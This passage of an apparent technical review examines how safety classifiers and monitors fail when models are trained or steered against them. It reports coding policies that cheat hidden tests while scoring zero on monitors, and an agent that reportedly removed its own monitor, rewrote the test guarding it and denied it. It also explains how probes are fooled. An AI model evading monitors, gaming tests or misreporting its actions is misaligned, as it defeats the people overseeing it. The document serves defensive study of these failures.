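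Wachi and colleagues also show that a developer can cap the risk of delivering an unsafe answer by limiting how strongly the ranking favours particular answers. If 1% of the passing answers are unsafe, and the selection is no more concentrated than a random pick from half of them, the risk stays below about 11% however many answers are sampled. Their measure of concentration is based on the chi-squared divergence, which is related to the KL divergence. The cap does not reduce the share of passing answers that are unsafe.

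Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested best-of-N steering on simulated robots. A fixed policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions, and a simulator predicted how safe each one was and how far it would advance the task. The researchers added errors to these predictions, such as random shifts of about 10 centimetres in objects' positions. In one test, the system dropped every candidate predicted to be unsafe and chose the one predicted to advance the task furthest from those that remained. On the same set of saved situations, it chose an unsafe action 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75.

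Part of this increase may be due to the resampling effect. Khattar and colleagues left out situations where no candidate passed, which can only be less common with 75 candidates than with five.

Over all 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, choosing among 75 candidates instead of taking the first one still reduced the share of episodes with a violation, from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect simulator the share fell to 4.5%, so the errors removed about four fifths of the possible benefit. In a banana-placing task, violations rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50, but the researchers picked that example because it showed such a rise, and each figure comes from only ten episodes. Picking a candidate at random with a preference for high scores, instead of always taking the top one, reduced violations by two or three percentage points under two of the three kinds of error and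 helped less under the third.

A classifier can also detect danger well but be bad at choosing among possible actions. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026), learned critics predicted whether a robot's next actions would break a safety rule. Their AUROC was as high as 0.864 over all situations, but fell to between 0.551 and 0.560, close to guessing, when they ranked 16 possible actions in the same situation. A critic given only the situation, without the proposed action, also reached 0.864, so the high figure mostly reflected how dangerous the situation was. By the same reasoning, a text classifier that mainly recognises dangerous prompts could do well in tests of blocking but be almost useless for choosing among answers to one prompt. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training situations offered both safe and unsafe actions, so Bolla's critics had few examples from which to learn ranking.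 More varied data might improve them.

### Guiding generation token by token

A classifier can also intervene before an answer is complete. At each step the model assigns a probability p to every possible next token. The system multiplies it by the classifier's estimate c that an answer continuing with that token will be safe, raised to a power g that sets the strength of the guidance:

p′(token) ∝ p(token)·c(token)^g

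If the estimates are exact and g is 1, then by Bayes' rule the result is the model's own distribution over safe answers. Resampling with a perfect classifier would give the same distribution but would discard samples to get it.

When the estimates are inexact, their errors matter more as g increases. In the invented example below, the model can continue in three ways, and the classifier rates an unsafe answer with unfamiliar wording slightly above a safe one.

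| Continuation | Classifier's estimate that it is safe | Model alone | g = 1 | g = 4 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly unsafe | 0.02 | 60% | 3% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Unsafe, unfamiliar wording | 0.97 | 10% | 26% | 31% | 60% |
| Safe | 0.90 | 30% | 71% | 69% | 40% |

Weak guidance cuts unsafe continuations from 70% to 29%, but strong guidance brings them back up to 60%. The guidance formula is the exponential formula from the section on optimisation, with the logarithm of c as the reward and g in place of 1/β. The guided system therefore samples from the kind of distribution that reinforcement learning would approach, without any training of the model.

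Guidance also needs a different kind of classifier from blocking, because it has to predict from a partial answer whether the full answer will be harmful. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to do nearly this. Cunningham and colleagues designed their probe's training loss so that the probe could rate a harmless opening as harmless even if harm came later. This prevents false alarms when a single flag ends the answer, but it makes the probe's scores less useful for choosing between openings in a guided system.

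Steering also takes more computation, since comparing 20 possible tokens at every step of a 500-token answer requires 10,000 classifier readings instead of 500. Cunningham and colleagues mention feeding classifier signals into sampling only as future work, so their low rates of refusals and successful attacks apply only to blocking.

### Changing activations when a probe fires

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs by adding or subtracting a direction. *GAPS* (2026) describes two ways to make this conditional. CAST steers only when the activations line up with a chosen direction, and DSAS scales the steering by the output of a trained probe. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a classifier first checks whether a prompt is about shutting the model down. If it is, the system tries up to five steering strengths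 and uses the smallest that changes the response enough.

It is tempting to check such a system by reading the probe again after steering. But if the system steers along the probe's own direction, the second reading is worthless as evidence that the steering worked. Let the probe's score be s = w·h, where h is the list of activations and w the probe's weights, and let the system subtract αw from h. The new score is

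w·(h − αw) = w·h − α(w·w) = s − α‖w‖²

The score falls by α‖w‖² for every h, whatever the model goes on to do.

For example, take two activations, h = (2, 1), and a probe with w = (1, 2). The score is 4, which the function σ turns into a 98% probability of cheating. Since ‖w‖² = 5, steering with α = 1.6 lowers the score by 8, to −4, and the probability to 2%. The activations are now (0.4, −2.2). Suppose the model cheats when another combination of the same activations, 2h₁ − h₂, is above zero. This combination is 3 both before steering (2×2 − 1) and after it (0.8 + 2.2), so the model still cheats even though the probe's estimate has fallen to 2%.

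If the model's decision depended on 2h₁ alone, the same steering would have cut that quantity from 4 to 0.8 and might have changed the behaviour. In general, if a decision depends on v·h, steering shifts that quantity by α(v·w), and the probe's new score contains no information about v. A probe can detect cheating very accurately even if its direction plays no part in causing the cheating, because the fit only requires activity along that direction to correlate with cheating.

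When the amount of steering is known and constant, adding α‖w‖² back to the probe's score recovers the original score, which is still evidence about the model before the intervention. Some systems instead choose α for each case so that the score reaches a fixed target, such as zero. Every case then has the same score, and the probe's AUROC drops to 0.5.

A second probe helps only if it measures something different from the first. If steering subtracts αw from the activations, where w is the first probe's weight vector, the score of a second probe with weights u falls by α(u·w). If u has the same length as w and a cosine similarity of 0.8 to it, the second score falls by 80% as much as the first. The shutdown experiment has a better test because it is based on the model's response. A developer could also run the steered model's text through a frozen, unsteered copy of the model and apply the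 probe there.

### Safety filters in robots

Robotics has a more formal way to let a classifier take control, called a safety filter. The filter checks each action that the robot's task controller proposes and replaces any that would make a failure unavoidable. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) extended such filters to failures that are hard to define with equations, such as spills. A learned world model compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts how each action would change it. A classifier trained on labelled failures outputs a margin ℓ(z), which is negative when the classifier detects a failure.

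The margin alone would come too late, because a vase may be certain to fall well before it has fallen. The filter therefore uses a value function, V, which looks ahead. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, compute it from the recursion

V(z) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(z) + γ·min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

Here z′ is the predicted state after action a, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The minimum records the worst margin along the way, and the maximum reflects the assumption that the robot will act as safely as it can from then on. The robot carries out the task controller's proposed action if it leads to a state whose value is above a small threshold. Otherwise, a fallback controller picks the action with the highest value.

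Suppose a vase has tipped so far that nothing can save it. The margin is +1 until the vase falls and −1 afterwards, and γ is 0.9. The value is −1 once the vase has fallen, −0.8 one step earlier and −0.62 two steps earlier, and it stays negative as far back as six steps. If the classifier wrongly scores the fallen vase +1, the value is +1 at all of those steps. A miss here therefore removes the warning from every state that leads to the failure, whereas a miss in a blocking system affects one output.

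Taking the maximum over actions also favours actions that the classifier wrongly rates as safe. If all ten actions open to the robot lead to failures, and the classifier misses each failure with an independent probability of 5%, there is a 40% chance that at least one action looks safe, and the fallback controller would then choose it. The task controller's weights never change, but researchers train the value function and the fallback controller on the classifier's margins, so both can learn its mistakes.

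The world model can make the same kind of mistake. In one example from Seo and colleagues, a model with no data on a car entering a dangerous area predicted that the car would jump out to safety. To prevent this, Seo and colleagues trained several networks to predict the next state and treated strong disagreement among them as a failure. They then tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one.

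| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did neither | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and uncertain predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The uncertainty-aware filter halved the failures but overrode more than a third of the controller's actions, and a fifth of the attempts still failed.

Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) had a simulated car cross a slippery patch that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. Their own filter compares each predicted state with what the cameras then show. When the error grows, the filter searches a wider neighbourhood of the predicted state and uses the lowest value it finds.

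They tested it in 480 runs on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin, replaying recorded throws under different filters. When the camera images arrived late, the method rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter. However, it can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong. The values it searches also still depend on the failure classifier, so a kind of failure that the classifier doesn't recognise could look safe throughout the neighbourhood it searches.

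Even an accurate failure classifier may work poorly for choosing actions. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) notes that a classifier with only two labels gives the value function no smooth slope, so the filter cannot distinguish safer actions from riskier ones until the last moment. Compressing the state can also lose information. If a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a filter calibrated to rarely accept failures will then reject the safe situation too.

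### Sharing a sensor between control and protection

Reactors and chemical plants have a simpler version of this problem. A control system keeps the pressure near its target, and a protection system shuts the plant down if the pressure gets too high. If both use the same sensor and it sticks at a low reading, the controller raises the pressure while the protection system detects nothing wrong.

In the United States, the rule for nuclear power plants is General Design Criterion 24, "Separation of Protection and Control Systems", in an appendix to *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*. It allows the two systems to share parts, provided that if a shared part fails, the rest of the protection system still meets all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. It also limits connections between the systems so that they do not significantly impair safety.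 A plant with four pressure channels might use one of them for control as well, if the other three meet the requirements without it. In its guidance for research reactors and other non-power facilities, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, assumes that most can keep the risk to the public acceptably small without this separation.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, requires the safety system to be independent enough that the control system does not compromise it. If a device's failure could both upset the process and disable the protection against that upset, the plant's operator may share the device between the two systems only after an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Emerson Automation Experts, a control-equipment maker's blog, reports that many existing plants use the same sensors and valves for both control and safety,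 partly to save money. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, says that the two systems' software can run in one controller, but that this makes their independence harder to demonstrate.

These rules partly apply to AI systems. If developers use a classifier both to steer a model and to show that the model is safe, the classifier is a shared sensor, and the rules rightly call for checking what protection would remain if its readings were wrong. But the rules mainly address components that break. A pressure sensor is no more likely to stick because a low reading would benefit the controller, whereas a system that searches for outputs with low scores makes the classifier's errors more frequent even though the classifier is working exactly as built.

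Several copies of one classifier don't provide the redundancy that several pressure sensors of the same model do, because the sensors seldom stick at the same moment, while the copies make the same mistake on the same output. In the resampling example, a final check by a second copy would leave the chance of delivering a violation at 31%. A different classifier that also caught 95% of violations would reduce it to about 1.6%, provided it caught the same share of the violations that the first one missed.

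## Keeping a separate check and testing whether the classifier was gamed

After a developer trains a model against a monitor, low scores from that monitor can mislead the developer about whether the training worked. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained nine coding models against monitors, then counted cheats with tests not used in training. Six of the models had a median score of zero on the monitor they had trained against, but their cheating rates ranged from 9% to 94%.

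The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each task was a short Python problem with three tests. The prompt showed one test, and a program that passed it earned the reward. The policy could cheat by writing a program that just returned the answer the visible test expected. Zhou and Tao counted a program as a cheat if it passed the visible test but failed at least one of the two hidden tests.

The policy also had to write at least 40 words of reasoning before its program, and two of the monitors measured how early in this reasoning it settled on an answer. A policy that cheats can settle immediately, because the visible test already contains the answer. Zhou and Tao cut the reasoning short, had the policy write a program at that point, and checked whether this program matched the one written after the full reasoning. One monitor did this at five points and combined the results. The other did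 it only at the 25% point, which took about a fifth of the computation. The third monitor was a linear probe on the policy's activations.

Zhou and Tao first required each monitor to pass an offline test on 256 answers from an unmonitored run, half of them cheats. The probe had an AUROC of 0.775, the five-point monitor 0.751 and the one-point monitor 0.732. A judge scored 0.505, close to guessing, so they did not train against it. They trained three policies against each of the other monitors, varying only the random seed among the three.

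| Monitor used in training | Answers that cheated | Answers that passed every test | Monitor's score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% | – |
| Probe | 95%, 97%, 96% | 1%, 1%, 1% | about 0 in all three runs |
| Five-point | 16%, 94%, 88% | 42%, 1%, 3% | median 0 in all three runs |
| One-point | 93%, 13%, 9% | 1%, 31%, 34% | median 0 in all three runs |

The policies that cheated most had learned to begin with generic text. One began all 128 of its final answers with a sentence about reading the test cases carefully. Its reasoning no longer revealed the program it would write, but 119 of its 120 cheats still copied the answer from the visible test. The average score was no better a guide to cheating than the median. Among the one-point runs, the policy that cheated on 93% of problems had the lowest average, 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 for the other two.

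Zhou and Tao acknowledge that their penalty made low scores easy to reach. It applied only to answers that settled earlier than their group's average, so it always favoured settling later, and a group of answers that settled equally late received no penalty. This helps explain the zero scores, but not why behaviour differed so much at the same score.

The experiment used one model, three seeds per monitor and a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001), a setting in which earlier research had often found evasion. The monitors were also only moderately accurate. Three runs are too few to estimate how often a monitor fails or to rank the monitors, but a few counterexamples are enough to show that a low score does not establish good behaviour. Even the policies that cheated least were not under control, and they might have got worse with more than 120 training steps, since one of the others began to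 cheat heavily only at step 96.

### A probe read at the wrong position

The probe failed for a different reason. In the offline test, Zhou and Tao read it at the end of the program. During training, the software first added a short exchange in which the model confirmed that it had answered truthfully, then read the probe at the end of that exchange. The score there was about one in a billion from the first recorded step, so the policies received almost no penalty and cheated about as much as the unmonitored one.

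This was a faulty connection, not evasion, though the final score would look the same either way. The problem would have been visible in the first few scores, because a monitor that starts at its minimum has no room to fall. A developer can check for this before training by running known examples of cheating through the exact code that will calculate the penalty. If they score no higher than honest answers, the penalty cannot discourage cheating, however well the monitor did offline.

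### What makes a check separate

Zhou and Tao could tell the runs apart because the hidden tests did not affect the reward or the choice of which version of a policy to examine. The tests also used different evidence than the monitors did. The tests ran the program, so nothing the policy wrote in its reasoning could change the result.

A check should also use data that the trained monitor has not seen. In an experiment on hidden objectives, Anthropic researchers used synthetic documents to teach a model that reward models make 52 particular errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They tested it on the other five and on errors they introduced only at test time, which showed whether it had learned a general aim or only the 47 behaviours it was trained on. A developer who trains a model not to cheat could hold back some loopholes in the same way, to find out whether it has stopped exploiting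 loopholes in general. Wong and colleagues made a smaller change of this kind when they tested their coding models. They renamed the function that runs the tests, so a model that had only memorised the old name could no longer cheat.

A probe on a different layer of the model is only partly separate from the monitor. In Wong and colleagues' runs, the representation drift stayed close to the monitored layer, so it would not have affected a probe on an early layer. But they had fitted the probes for all the layers on the same examples, and the policies had first got past the monitor by changing their text. A second probe with the same gaps in its training data could miss those answers too.

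No check is perfectly separate from training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that very few measures have exactly zero correlation with alignment, so an ordinary training objective already includes many that correlate with it. It also argues that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment afterwards. Developers therefore need to record every signal that has affected the reward, the training data or the choice of model.

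The system must also be unable to edit its monitor. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes an October 2026 report in which OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed its own monitor, replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent, and then denied removing the monitor.

### Measuring how often a check misses

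Developers also need to know how often the check misses a bad model, and they usually measure this by testing it on models with known faults. In one trial, Anthropic had a person and an automated auditing agent examine five models together. They identified all three that were built to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. This is encouraging, but three cases are too few to establish a low miss rate, because a check that missed 63% of such models would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

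Anthropic's AuditBench provides a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. If a check caught all 56 and the cases were independent, a developer could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than about 5% of such models. However, each behaviour appears in four versions. If a check always catches either all four or none, there are only 14 independent cases, and that figure rises to about 19%.

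The result also depends on how the researchers planted the fault. Before they trained the models not to confess, models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations admitted it on about 9% of held-out prompts, compared with about 51% for models that had learned it from synthetic documents. Asking the model would look like a much better check on the models trained on documents. Redwood Research cautions that it is unclear how well success on planted faults transfers to real ones, and notes that one recent exercise failed to identify the faulty model.

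### Selection uses up a check

A held-out check can lose its value without ever entering the reward. Suppose a training method produces only cheating models, and the check misses 20% of them. If developers keep retraining until a model passes, the chance that at least one of k models passes is

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

where m is the miss rate. After five models it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

| Miss rate | 1 model | 2 models | 5 models | 10 models |
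|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

These figures assume that the check has an independent chance of missing each model. If all five models cheat in the same way, and the check either always detects that way of cheating or never does, retraining doesn't make a miss more likely. But developers usually change something between attempts, which may change how the next model cheats.

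The number of failed attempts matters as much as the final pass. Suppose a developer thinks a method is equally likely to produce only honest models or only cheating ones, and honest models pass the check 95% of the time. If the first model passes, there is an 83% chance that it is honest. If the developer's manager hears only that one of up to five models passed, the chance is 60%. If the manager hears that four models failed before the fifth passed, the model is almost certainly a cheat, because four honest models in a row would fail only about six times in a million. (In MacDermott's argument for validation, each attempt used a new training idea with its own chance of success, so earlier failures revealed nothing about the next model.)

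In a fictional scenario from Redwood Research, developers adjust an AI agent's training until their lie detectors stop firing. The agent drifts back into misalignment, and each correction works a little less well than the last. Developers never remove the agents that the detectors miss, so undetectable misalignment becomes more common over time. The story is not evidence that this will happen, but the mechanism requires only that the detectors miss some kinds of misalignment. If the detectors can recognise 80 out of 100 faulty models and developers discard those, the detectors will catch none of the remaining 20.

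Developers can limit the damage by selecting on one set of measures and testing on another. Anthropic (2026) did this in a study of automated alignment researchers, agents built with Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent tried to fix one fault in a target model. It repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and measured the result on safety benchmarks. Anthropic then tested the best method on a held-out benchmark and in open-ended audits. Across ten faults, the best methods significantly reduced the targeted fault and also worked beyond the benchmarks used in the search, which shows that selecting on a measure can produce real improvement. However, if Anthropic had sent the agents back to raise their scores on the held-out benchmark, that benchmark would have become part of the search and no longer been a separate check.

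### Evasion that carries over to other judges

A classifier that has never influenced training can still be fooled by a policy trained against a different classifier. Wong and colleagues measured this in three of the runs in which they penalised hacks flagged by the Qwen3 235B judge. They compared accuracy before training with accuracy over the last 20 steps, both for that judge and for three judges that had not influenced training.

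| Judge | Used in training | Accuracy before | Reported fall | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Yes | 86% | 43 | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 87% | 34 | 19 to 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | No | 92% | 33 | 14 to 51 |
| GLM 5.1 | No | 85% | 30 | 12 to 48 |

Wong and colleagues give the falls in accuracy as percentages without specifying whether these are percentage points or shares of the starting accuracy. They are probably points, since the paper reports other differences between rates that way. If so, Qwen's accuracy ended at about 43%, and the other judges' between 53% and 59%. If the falls are relative, Qwen ended at about 49% and the others between 57% and 62%. The judges that played no part in training did badly either way.

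Some of the fall in accuracy may have happened because hacks became more common during training. Before training, Qwen caught 67% of hacks but was right about more than 96% of other answers. If nearly all the answers at the end were hacks, its accuracy would have dropped by about 18 points even if it judged each kind of answer as well as before. The same applies to GLM. But Kimi and DeepSeek had caught 87% and 84% of hacks, so the changing mix could explain at most about five points of Kimi's fall and three of DeepSeek's. Their results are the best evidence that hacks which got past Qwen also got past other judges.

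The evidence comes from only three runs, with wide intervals. All four judges used the same prompt, and Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have held up better. A judge from another company is therefore not automatically a separate check, especially if it follows the same instructions.

A classifier's catch rate depends on the policy it monitors. In the coding test from *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the same frozen monitor caught 1.4% of a policy's cheats before the new training and 54.5% after it. A developer should therefore measure a held-out classifier's catch rate on cheats by the policy it will monitor.

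### A test procedure

Before training begins, the developer should save a copy of the starting model and a set of known cheats and honest answers. The developer should also decide then which training run to deploy and what results would count as failure, because these decisions are harder to make fairly after seeing the results.

Hidden behavioural tests should come first because they directly measure how often the policy cheats. The monitor's flag rate cannot replace them because it falls both when the policy cheats less and when it hides its cheating better.

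The tests should also show whether the policy can still do the task. In Zhou and Tao's three runs with less cheating, between 70% and 79% of the answers that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones, compared with at most about 3% in the other runs. So the difference in cheating wasn't only due to some policies becoming too poor at coding to pass any test.

Hidden tests can also miss problems. A program that hard-codes many answers could pass both of Zhou and Tao's hidden tests without solving the problem in general. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also acknowledges that Astra's awareness of being evaluated limits what can be learned from its alignment tests. According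 to Transformer, a publication about AI, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning much more often than Sol did. Redwood argues that many current evaluations share this weakness, so combining them adds little assurance.

The developer should next run the held-out classifier on the trained policy's answers and calculate what share of the cheats found by the hidden tests it catches. If that share is as high as before training, the developer can use the classifier, with some caution, on tasks that have no hidden tests. If it has fallen along with the trained monitor's, the policy's evasion also works on the held-out classifier.

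The trained monitor's scores are still useful if the developer plots them separately for cheats and honest answers, before and after training. If there are fewer cheats after training and they score as high as before, the policy has probably improved. If the remaining cheats score like honest answers, that suggests evasion. If they score just below the threshold, as many of the undetected lies did in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a lower threshold might catch them. Developers need to save the raw scores throughout training to make these comparisons. Zhou and Tao logged only the standardised penalties, so they could not reconstruct how the scores had changed.

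If the monitor is a probe, the developer should also run the same text through the old and new models, as Wong and colleagues did, to separate representation drift from changes in the text. Zhou and Tao did something similar, using their unmonitored policy as the fixed model that processed the text. They applied the probe at the end of the program, where it worked. The table gives average scores for three of the ten policies.

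| Policy | Answers that cheated | Score with the unmonitored policy's activations | Score with the policy's own activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored | 98% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Five-point, third seed | 88% | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Five-point, first seed | 16% | 0.25 | 0.54 |

When the probe used each policy's own activations, it rated the policy that cheated on 88% of problems as safer than the one that cheated on 16%. The fixed reader ranked them correctly. The probe's scores had drifted even though neither policy was trained against it.

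Zhou and Tao conclude that these readings can't show whether a policy is under control, because the scores overlap between the two groups of runs. But the scores overlap only when the policies read their own text. With the fixed reader, the three runs with less cheating had average scores between 0.10 and 0.25, and the other seven had average scores between 0.32 and 0.75. This is encouraging for probes on frozen copies, although the gap is small and no one chose a threshold in advance.

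The developer should also run the stored cheats through both models. If the probe catches fewer of them using the new model's activations, training has made the probe a worse monitor, even if the new model behaves well.

All these tests need several training runs. If a method produces a cheating policy in a third of runs, three runs will all look acceptable 30% of the time, and ten runs will do so about 2% of the time. Thousands of answers from one run can't replace a second run, because they all come from the same policy. With several runs, a developer may be tempted to deploy the one with the best results. Because this is selection again, a developer who does it needs a further check that did not influence the choice.

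Finally, people should read a random sample of answers, including ones that no classifier flagged, without knowing the scores or which model wrote them. Zhou and Tao read 90 failed answers from the three runs with less cheating and classed 88 as real attempts with mistakes and two as empty or garbled. This was worth checking because an earlier run, which they discarded, had collapsed into repeating the visible test. Reading can also distinguish behaviours that automatic labels lump together. In one cheating run, 86 of the 113 answers labelled as cheating were not simply copied from the visible test, and Zhou and Tao have not established how the model produced them.

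The sample has to be large enough to find rare problems. If reviewers read 300 answers and find no previously undetected cheats, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers are undetected cheats the reviewers would recognise. Reviewers can also test the automatic graders. In a blinded comparison, Wong and colleagues found that people agreed with the automatic grader on 96% of 50 medical answers (95% interval 87% to 99%).

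People may not notice a pattern spread thinly over thousands of answers. Wong and colleagues therefore had a language model compare answers from different runs and propose traits that might help hacks get past the judge. It proposed 80, and people rejected eight. The researchers could test 70 traits and text measures, and found that 37 were statistically significantly related to the judge's accuracy, when chance alone would produce three or four. They treat the significance levels as approximate because answers from the same run are not independent.

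The table sets out the most likely explanation for each combination of results.

| Trained monitor's flags | Cheating in hidden tests | Held-out classifier's catch rate | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Falls | Unchanged | The policy has improved |
| Fall | Unchanged | Unchanged | The policy evades the trained monitor only |
| Fall | Unchanged | Falls | The evasion has carried over to other classifiers |
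| Fall | Falls | Falls | The policy has improved but is now harder to monitor |
| Near zero from the first step | Unchanged or rises | Unchanged | The trained monitor was never working properly |

### What to do after a failure

If the held-out classifier catches cheating that the trained monitor missed, the developer could add the held-out classifier to the penalty. This may well reduce the cheating, but training will also favour any cheats that both classifiers miss. A low score on the held-out classifier will then be no better evidence of good behaviour than a low score on the first. A developer with only one held-out classifier would have no separate classifier left to check whether the second round of training had worked.

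It is usually better to find the cause of the failure. If the monitor was connected wrongly, the developer can fix the connection and repeat the run. If the policy cheats because the task rewards it, the developer can remove the incentive by repairing the tests, without using up a classifier. When evasion has a recognisable form, such as the generic openings in Zhou and Tao's runs, the developer can collect new examples of it, improve the trained monitor and restart from a version of the model saved before the evasion began. A policy that behaves well but has become harder to monitor needs a new probe, or a probe on a frozen copy, before anyone relies on the probe's readings.

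Each of these repairs still passes some information from the held-out check into training. A pass-or-fail verdict reveals less than a score for every answer, so one team could run the check and give the training team only the verdict. Developers should also count how often they have used the check. By the calculation above, if they want at most a 10% chance of passing a cheating model, they can use a check that misses 5% of such models twice, and one that misses 1% ten times. A check that misses 20% isn't reliable enough to use even once. Developers can keep several checks in reserve and retire each one after it has guided too many decisions.

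OpenAI described a repair of this kind in a July 2026 statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. During limited internal use, a model it had trained to work by itself for very long periods tried to get round the restrictions of its test environment. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under continued monitoring. Because the new evaluations came from known failures and guided the repair, passing them mainly shows that OpenAI fixed those failures. It has to rely on the monitoring to find others, and the monitoring must stay out of the model's training to remain a separate check.
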